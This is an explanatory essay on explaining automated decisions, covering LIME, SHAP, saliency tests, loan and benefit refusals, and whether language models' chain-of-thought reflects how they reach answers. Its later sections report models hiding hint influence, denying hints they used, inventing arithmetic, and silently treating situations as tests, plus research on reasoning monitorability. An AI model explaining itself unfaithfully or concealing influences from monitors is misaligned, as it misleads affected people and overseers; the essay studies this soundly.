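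LIME can produce either answer, depending on a technical setting that few applicants will have heard of. Suppose it tries all four combinations of high or low income with a long or short time in the job. If the setting gives them equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives each input 5 points. If it gives no weight to the combination of low income and a short time in the job, because that is least like the applicant, the sum gives each input 10.

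The shares also depend on the comparison group. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and half, independently, have a long time in the job. The average bonus is then 2.5 points, which leaves 7.5 to divide in the first applicant's case. For her and two others, the results are:

| Income, time in the job | Bonus | Share of income | Share of time in the job | Effect of changing only income | Effect of changing only time in the job |
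|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, long | 10 | +3.75 | +3.75 | −10 | −10 |
| High, short | 0 | +1.25 | −3.75 | 0 | +10 |
| Low, short | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second applicant's income has a positive share, yet she would score the same with a low income. The third might conclude from her shares that a higher income would raise her score, but it would do so only if she also stayed longer in her job. A counterfactual search would have to change both her income and her time in the job.

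Lundberg and colleagues propose a partial remedy: reporting the effect of combinations separately. Compared with someone who has neither advantage, the first applicant would get 0 points for income alone, 0 for time in the job alone and 10 for the two together, which describes the rule exactly. With twenty inputs, however, there are 190 pairs to report, and a network can also combine three or more inputs at once.

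### Heatmaps that did not depend on the model

In this example we know the rule, so we can check the explanations against it. Nobody knows the rule a real network follows, so researchers have had to find indirect tests.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran early tests of heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. In both tests, a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal.

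When the researchers randomised the network, the heatmaps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed. Those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture and has learned nothing. Some other methods gave mixed results. A bird was still visible in their heatmaps after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the marks for and against "bird" were scrambled.

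Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't judge a heatmap by whether it looks sensible. If the heatmap of a medical scan would look the same for a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Later work has qualified the verdict on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects, Guided BackProp highlighted the one that determined the label and passed a modified test. The tests are still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies one of them to a new kind of image model. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, not that it describes the network correctly.

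### Models built to mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, which often differ visibly from real ones. A dishonest developer can exploit this, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect an emissions test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that used only race or gender to classify real people but ignored both on artificial cases. Some models used data on 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and others used data on 1,000 German loan applicants.

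For the defendants, LIME ranked a meaningless invented input above race in every case the researchers tested. SHAP did so in 84% of cases. It was somewhat harder to fool partly because its shares have to add up to the score. Researchers were still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), years later.

The experiment shows that someone determined to hide discrimination can do so, but not that honest lenders' explanations usually hide it. The models it used were also extreme. LIME would fail to reveal the bias in a model that rates every Black defendant as high-risk and nobody else, but anyone who compared the model's ratings of Black and white defendants would notice at once. This supports Taylor's advice to judge systems by their outcomes. A regulator shouldn't accept a list of important inputs as proof that a lender ignores race, especially if the lender chose the method that produced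 the list.

### Choosing between explanations

Even an honest lender may have to choose between two explanation methods that disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

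The interviewees wanted the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, since the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement. For example, if two methods each list their top five inputs and three are the same, they agree on 60%. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, for many types of model.

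They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. If professionals choose explanations this way, a refused applicant has little reason to trust the one she receives.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare developers some confusion, and a model on which the methods agree may be usefully simpler. But two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement is only weak evidence that an explanation is true, which is what the applicant wants to know.

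### Why a share can't say what would help

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), proves a limit on what any improvement to a large class of explanation methods could achieve. In these methods, the features' shares add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their separate explanations. Shapley values have both properties.

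Suppose a third of applicants earn 20,000, a third 40,000 and a third 60,000, and two networks score them on income alone.

| Income | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 60,000 | 25 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 20 on both networks, and her income has a share of +5 on both. If her income rises to 60,000, her score goes up by 5 points on network A and down by 10 on network B, so she can't tell from the share whether earning more would raise or lower her score.

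Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the possible models are complex enough, then for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Someone who knows only the share therefore can't count on predicting whether a change would help any better than by random guessing.

A lender can get around the theorem by forcing its network's score to rise with income, which rules out network B, or by entering the higher income and looking at the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that dividing a score among single inputs fails even for very simple models if some inputs are correlated, but proves that dividing it among groups of inputs can work. A lender might then report one share for "employment" instead of separate shares for income and time in the job.

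Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation, built by a different system with a different logic, not the model that refused her application. This is fair for LIME, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the altered application through the network, because the result is a fact about the network itself. An applicant who knows such facts may still have no good argument against the refusal.

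### Changing the next decision or the last one

So far, the explanations have mostly shown applicants what to do next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that recourse and contestability need different information, partly because they involve different relationships with the lender. A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants advice, which the lender has little reason to withhold, whereas a person contesting a refusal believes it was a mistake, and the lender may not want her to find out that it was.

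Recourse and complaints also require different facts. For recourse, the applicant needs to know what she can change, such as her savings. The facts that matter most in a complaint are often ones she can't change, such as her race or age. A single counterfactual from the lender is unlikely to serve both purposes.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by whether the rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. When recourse succeeds, a borrower who would have defaulted becomes one who will repay, and the lender changes its decision accordingly. When contestation succeeds, the borrower would have repaid all along, and only the decision changes. To say when contestation should succeed, the researchers first have to define a correct decision.

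### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define correctness by the lender's own aims. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches whether the applicant would repay, which is what the lender cares about. Nobody knows this when the decision is made. It is "epistemically correct" if it applies the lender's threshold to the true probability that someone with the applicant's record repays. The actual decision may differ from the epistemically correct one because the network only estimates that probability and the record may contain errors.

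Suppose the lender requires an 80% probability of repayment. People with exactly this applicant's record repay 85% of the time, but the network estimates 70%, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically wrong, but if she is among the 15% who would have defaulted, it is normatively correct by luck.

A complaint can therefore establish any of four things, from the weakest to the strongest:

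- the network's estimate is off for someone with a similar record
- the network decides wrongly about someone with a similar record
- it decided wrongly about this applicant, given her record
- it misjudged whether she would repay

Only the last two are grounds for reversing her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME, counterfactuals and similar explanations establish at most the first two.

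In one example from the German loan data, a model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Most people would say that such similar requests deserve the same answer, and that asking for 38 more shouldn't help. If they are right, the model made a mistake. But perhaps both requests deserved a refusal, in which case the applicant got the correct decision and the mistake would be approving the larger loan.

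LIME gave an even weaker result for this applicant. It assigned the requested amount a positive weight, so the model's estimates rose with the amount. This shows that some estimates for similar applications were wrong, but wrong estimates don't always change a decision. People's sense of what should matter is also sometimes mistaken. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who can't legally sign the contract.

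Freiesleben and colleagues' example used a decision tree that they had let grow without limit. It was right only 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a much smaller tree. A careful lender's model would probably be less erratic. The logical point still holds, but it doesn't make such evidence worthless. A refusal that flips over 38 suggests that the model is unstable near this applicant, which is a good reason to look more closely at her case.

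### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of stronger evidence: equally good models that give different results, errors in the applicant's record, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

Suppose the lender trains ten networks in the same way, starting from different random numbers, and they are all about equally accurate. Seven refuse the applicant and three approve her. If she deserves a loan, seven of the networks are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, three are. Either way, a network chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The lender's own network also started from random numbers, so the same minimum applies to its refusal of her.

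A lender that refuses applicants over a 20% risk of default can't easily dismiss a 30% risk that it has misjudged one. But this kind of calculation can never guarantee a chance of error above 50%, and here most of the networks' outputs support the refusal. The disagreement seems a better reason to have an employee review the case than to reverse the refusal automatically. The lender must also draw the ten networks at random and without looking at her application, or it could pick ones that agree. Even if all ten reject her application, they could all be wrong in the same way.

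Errors in the record make a stronger case. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant in the points table should have scored 26 instead of 16. With a network, the lender can correct the record and run the application again. If it now passes, the lender has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own network. The applicant needs to see the record and test corrections, but she doesn't need an explanation of how the network works.

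The network may also have no input for an important fact. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because her employer paid everyone's wages three weeks late. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They prove that if the lender could calculate the true probabilities, using extra facts would never increase its expected number of mistakes.

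Real lenders can't calculate them, so an employee has to guess how much the late wages matter. Most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied made such guesses badly. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is hard to use in practice. The applicant has to argue that the evidence changes her chances of repaying, and the outcome may depend on how well she argues.

They leave aside a large group of complaints that aren't about the accuracy of predictions. A lender can predict repayment perfectly and still discriminate, and an applicant may object to the lender's aims or its approval threshold. They suggest that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, although courts haven't ruled that it does.

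### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote use a lower standard, by which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't justify a reversal. The loan decision that depended on asking for 38 more might meet this standard. They then ask how well counterfactuals reveal different kinds of failure.

Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. Suppose Kenji learns that an employer would have interviewed him if he had been white, with everything else the same. That gives him grounds for a complaint, even if the employer's software also reports that one more year of experience would have been enough. This is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues, because Kenji's complaint is that his race made a difference at all, not that the employer misjudged his ability.

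But the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. The employer might interview her if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out any that would make it look bad. Huang and Grote, following other philosophers, call this "explanation hacking".

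They also describe cases in which a model is reliable in general but wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The link between veganism and fatigue makes sense because vegan diets are often low in iron. But it doesn't apply to Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see this if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

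Counterfactuals are an indirect way to find errors in the data. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly, she will discover the error only if the counterfactual happens to mention her debts and gives a figure she already meets. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

### Letting applicants put their own questions

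Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves. Kenji could then ask about race, even if the employer would have preferred to tell him about something else. He could also draw on things he knows about himself that no software could use to choose a counterfactual for him.

The number of questions has to be limited because someone who could query a model without restriction might reconstruct it or infer private information about other people. Applicants might also use the answers to game the system, which is easier for people with money and education. Many applicants also wouldn't know what to ask. Kyle Behm, for example, knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it could affect his results on a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their questions, as a doctor helps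 a patient work out which habits might be causing a headache. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much expense is tolerable.

The refused loan applicant could learn a lot from five queries if the lender first showed her the record. She might find the wrongly recorded missed payment and use one query to see whether removing it changes the result. If it does, she can demand a reversal without further queries. If it doesn't, she could try her old address, then a different age, then both together. If the application passes with her old address, she still can't say that the refusal was wrong, since people who have moved recently may default more often. But she can ask for a review, and the lender can no longer tell her that her address made no difference.

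## Language models that explain their own answers

The methods for explaining a lender's network all need someone to query the network and interpret the results. A language model seems to make this unnecessary, because anyone can ask it why it gave an answer and get a reply in ordinary sentences. For example, a benefits office could give the model a claimant's file and ask whether she qualifies for a disability benefit. If the model outputs "refuse" and three clear paragraphs of reasons, the office can send her those paragraphs almost unchanged.

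The model's paragraphs explain the refusal only if they describe what led to it. They appear to give the claimant nearly everything else people want from an explanation. The text is concise and intelligible, as the CJEU requires, and it connects the rule to the facts of her case, as Górski thinks a justification should. She can also ask whether a letter from a specialist would have helped, and the model will produce an answer at little cost.

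### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model can answer first and give reasons later if someone asks. It can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers get a model to do this by asking for step-by-step reasoning or by training it to reason this way. Models with a lot of this training are called reasoning models, and they write their steps in a passage separate from the answer.

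Reasons that a model gives after its answer are less closely connected to that answer than reasons it gives beforehand. The model produces them as a likely continuation of the text so far, which already includes the answer "refuse". It therefore tends to give plausible reasons for refusal whether or not they influenced the answer, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choosing faces they had actually rejected.

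Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because the model uses its earlier text as it continues. Writing these steps often makes answers more accurate. But the model also performs a vast number of calculations that never appear in the text, and these alone may determine the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a stored answer to "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the result, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The mismatch does no harm in arithmetic, since anyone can follow the stated method and see that the answer is 95. The claimant can check the refusal of her claim in the same way only if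 the rules leave no room for judgement.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's calculations is difficult, so researchers mostly use an indirect test. They plant something in the question that will influence the answer, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version that uses questions the model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model then gives that answer, the hint is very probably the cause. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the suggested answer by chance. A second language model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

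Suppose a model answers 800 questions correctly without the hint, and adding the hint makes it switch to the suggested wrong answer on 200 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 600 questions don't count, because there was no influence to disclose.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

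In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that training the models on whether their answers were right improved disclosure at first but soon stopped helping. Models sometimes also misstate how they reached an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote several steps of working, including some invented arithmetic, that ended in 4.

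Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training in step-by-step reasoning seems to help a good deal. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in another study, so the rates depend heavily on the test, and a benefits office can't use either figure to predict how often its own letters would leave something out.

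### Where the acknowledgement appears

More recent studies analyze a model's reasoning separately from the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
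| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the reasoning and the answer would have learned of the hint's influence in 88% of cases, a much higher rate than Chen and colleagues found, compared with about 33% for someone who read only the answer. A claimant who gets a letter sees only the answer. The office could find out much more if it kept the reasoning and read it.

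Disclosure also varies with the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between families of models, but models in every family acknowledged hints that exerted social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A caseworker's note in the claimant's file that she "seems to be exaggerating" is probably more like social pressure than rule-breaking, so a model may be less likely to disclose that the note influenced its answer.

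*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Lincoln, and the answers reliably changed. When asked to explain those answers, the models almost never mentioned the inserted sentence, even when it was blatantly improper and had obviously caused the change. Qwen3-235B had one of the higher disclosure rates, at only 17.9%. In this experiment, the written reasoning was a cause of the answer, but the later explanation usually left it out. An office that wants to know why a model refused someone therefore learns more from the reasoning the model wrote before answering than from asking it afterwards.

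### Whether written reasoning explains anything

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used the technique treated it as a way of interpreting models, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. In their view, the reasoning has to meet three conditions:

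- it is sound, so each step follows by the appropriate standards
- it is causally relevant, so replacing a step by its opposite would change the answer
- it is complete, so it discloses all the relevant causes

A well-written refusal can easily meet the first condition and fail the other two. Explanations often lack causal relevance, even for simple problems. In one example, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. In another, a model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues suspect this happens because a language model calculates along many paths at once, several of which may lead to the same answer, while a text can follow only one path at a time. They acknowledge that much of the evidence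 for this comes from smaller models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still describe other things that mattered. They gave three small models hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and the usual test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning classed as unfaithful had affected the answers.

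Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, though below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. But the chance would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶) even if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, and the claimant gets only one letter. When the hint was hidden in formatting instead of attributed to a professor, extra attempts made little difference.

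Their most useful finding is that a hint can affect the answer by shaping the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, the caseworker's remark about exaggeration might lead the model to dwell on the day the claimant walked to the shops and pass over the four days she spent in bed. That reasoning would help produce the refusal, so Zaman and Srivastava are right that it would be odd to call it a mere rationalisation. But the claimant most needs to know about the remark, so for her an explanation that omits it is little better than an unfaithful one.

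A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written steps tend to be faithful in such cases, and other research showing that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. Calculating someone's entitlement over eighteen months of irregular earnings probably requires written steps. Judging whether a claimant is credible may not, in which case the model would be writing its reasoning after it had settled on an answer.

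Written reasoning is better evidence of what influenced an answer than of what didn't. If the model writes that it distrusts the claimant because of her nationality, the office has good reason to stop and investigate, but it learns very little when the reasoning doesn't mention nationality. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile AI safety method.

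Some researchers think a good explanation can be valuable even if it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training, but explains it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook reasoning against the patient's symptoms, and if it holds up, the patient gets the right treatment for a good reason. This defence is fair only if someone competent checks the reasoning. Barez and colleagues object that an unfaithful explanation could also hide systematic errors, which show only in what the model actually responded to.

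### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's text is an unreliable guide to its calculations, researchers can try to examine the calculations themselves. This is usually called interpretability research, and it differs from LIME and Shapley values, which vary a model's inputs without looking inside it. While a language model processes a text, it represents the information in long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can, for example, swap some activations for others and see whether the answer changes, to test whether a written step has any counterpart in the calculation.

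*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate a language model's activations into sentences. The researchers made two copies of a model. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The two were trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction less accurate, so training pushes the first copy to include it.

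Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to examine it. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its text never mentioned this. Other methods supported the finding. The descriptions also revealed what a model had inferred about users from context, such as their gender or occupation. A benefits office would want to know whether its model had made such inferences about claimants. But a model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its decision, so the office would still have to test whether the inferred gender made any difference.

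The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. The first copy could add a false detail without penalty if the second learned to ignore it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they do not train for faithfulness, although by their measurements the descriptions became more informative during training. The translation is therefore another explanation that someone has to check, as we would expect from Durán and Jongsma's regress.

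Nobody can yet fully explain to a claimant or a court how a large language model reached an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The team has already done a lot of this work, including investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents, but Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate the tools that monitor a model's activations. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al.) described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering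 to more practical problems.

The written reasoning may also be leaving out more of how a model reaches its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI link this ability to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better after this stage are also better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because it comes with the improvement they are working for. A benefits office that upgrades to a more capable model may get more accurate decisions and more polished letters, but a poorer record of how the model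 reached those decisions.

However, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2025 study that found signs that language models can introspect on their internal states. If developers could make that ability dependable, a model's stated reasons would be better evidence of how it reached its answer. The experiment with inserted sentences suggests that the ability is still far from dependable.

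### A refusal from the benefits office

The office's letter tells the claimant that she was refused "because the medical evidence does not show that you are unable to work". She will read this as an account of how the office reached its decision, but the office doesn't know whether that account is true. A language model can't be held accountable for a false statement, but the office can, because it sent the letter in its own name. It would be misleading her even if everything the letter said about her health were correct.

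Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, suggests a less demanding standard. He says we should treat reason-giving as a public practice, and ask whether the reasons are intelligible and meet accepted moral standards. He argues that it is a mistake to expect a language model to reveal its true reasons as a person might, because its decision-making is spread over billions of parameters. By this standard, the letter could be acceptable even if it does not report what caused the decision.

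That seems right for some refusals. Suppose the benefit is only for people with savings below 16,000, and the letter gives the claimant's savings as 18,000. If both facts are correct, the law requires a refusal, however the model produced its answer. She can check the figure against her bank statement, and if it is wrong, the office has to withdraw the only reason it gave.

The medical judgement is different, because the same evidence might support either answer. If the caseworker's remark decided the outcome, the claimant may spend two months getting a new specialist's report to answer the reasons in the letter, none of which caused the refusal. The remark is still in the file, so the model may refuse her again and produce an equally fluent reason for discounting the report. An office that gave her no reasons would at least not have sent her after the wrong evidence. The letter's fluency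 makes this worse, since the experiment with imaginary court rulings found that people who receive an explanation are less inclined to appeal.

Caseworkers also write letters that rationalise their decisions. But the office can run the researchers' hint test on the model, using real remarks as the hints, and it can't test caseworkers this way. An office that can afford to automate its decisions can also afford this test. Suppose it takes 1,000 refused claims with a remark like this in the file and runs each of them again unchanged. Because the model's output varies between runs, 30 now come out as awards. When the office removes the remarks, 80 do. The remarks therefore account for roughly 50 refusals, and if hardly any of the 1,000 letters mention them, the office knows that its letters leave out something important. It could then remove such remarks from every file before giving it to the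 model.

The test works only for influences that someone has thought of. For refusals that depend on judgement, the office therefore needs a person to decide the claim on the evidence and write the reasons before reading the model's. If they read the model's explanation first, they will probably find it convincing, and their review will add little. The model could still do the arithmetic, find the relevant pages in a long file, or approve the clear cases, because none of these tasks requires the claimant to believe the model's explanation of its own answer. If the claimant appeals a refusal, the tribunal should get the whole file, including the caseworker's remark and any reasoning the model wrote.
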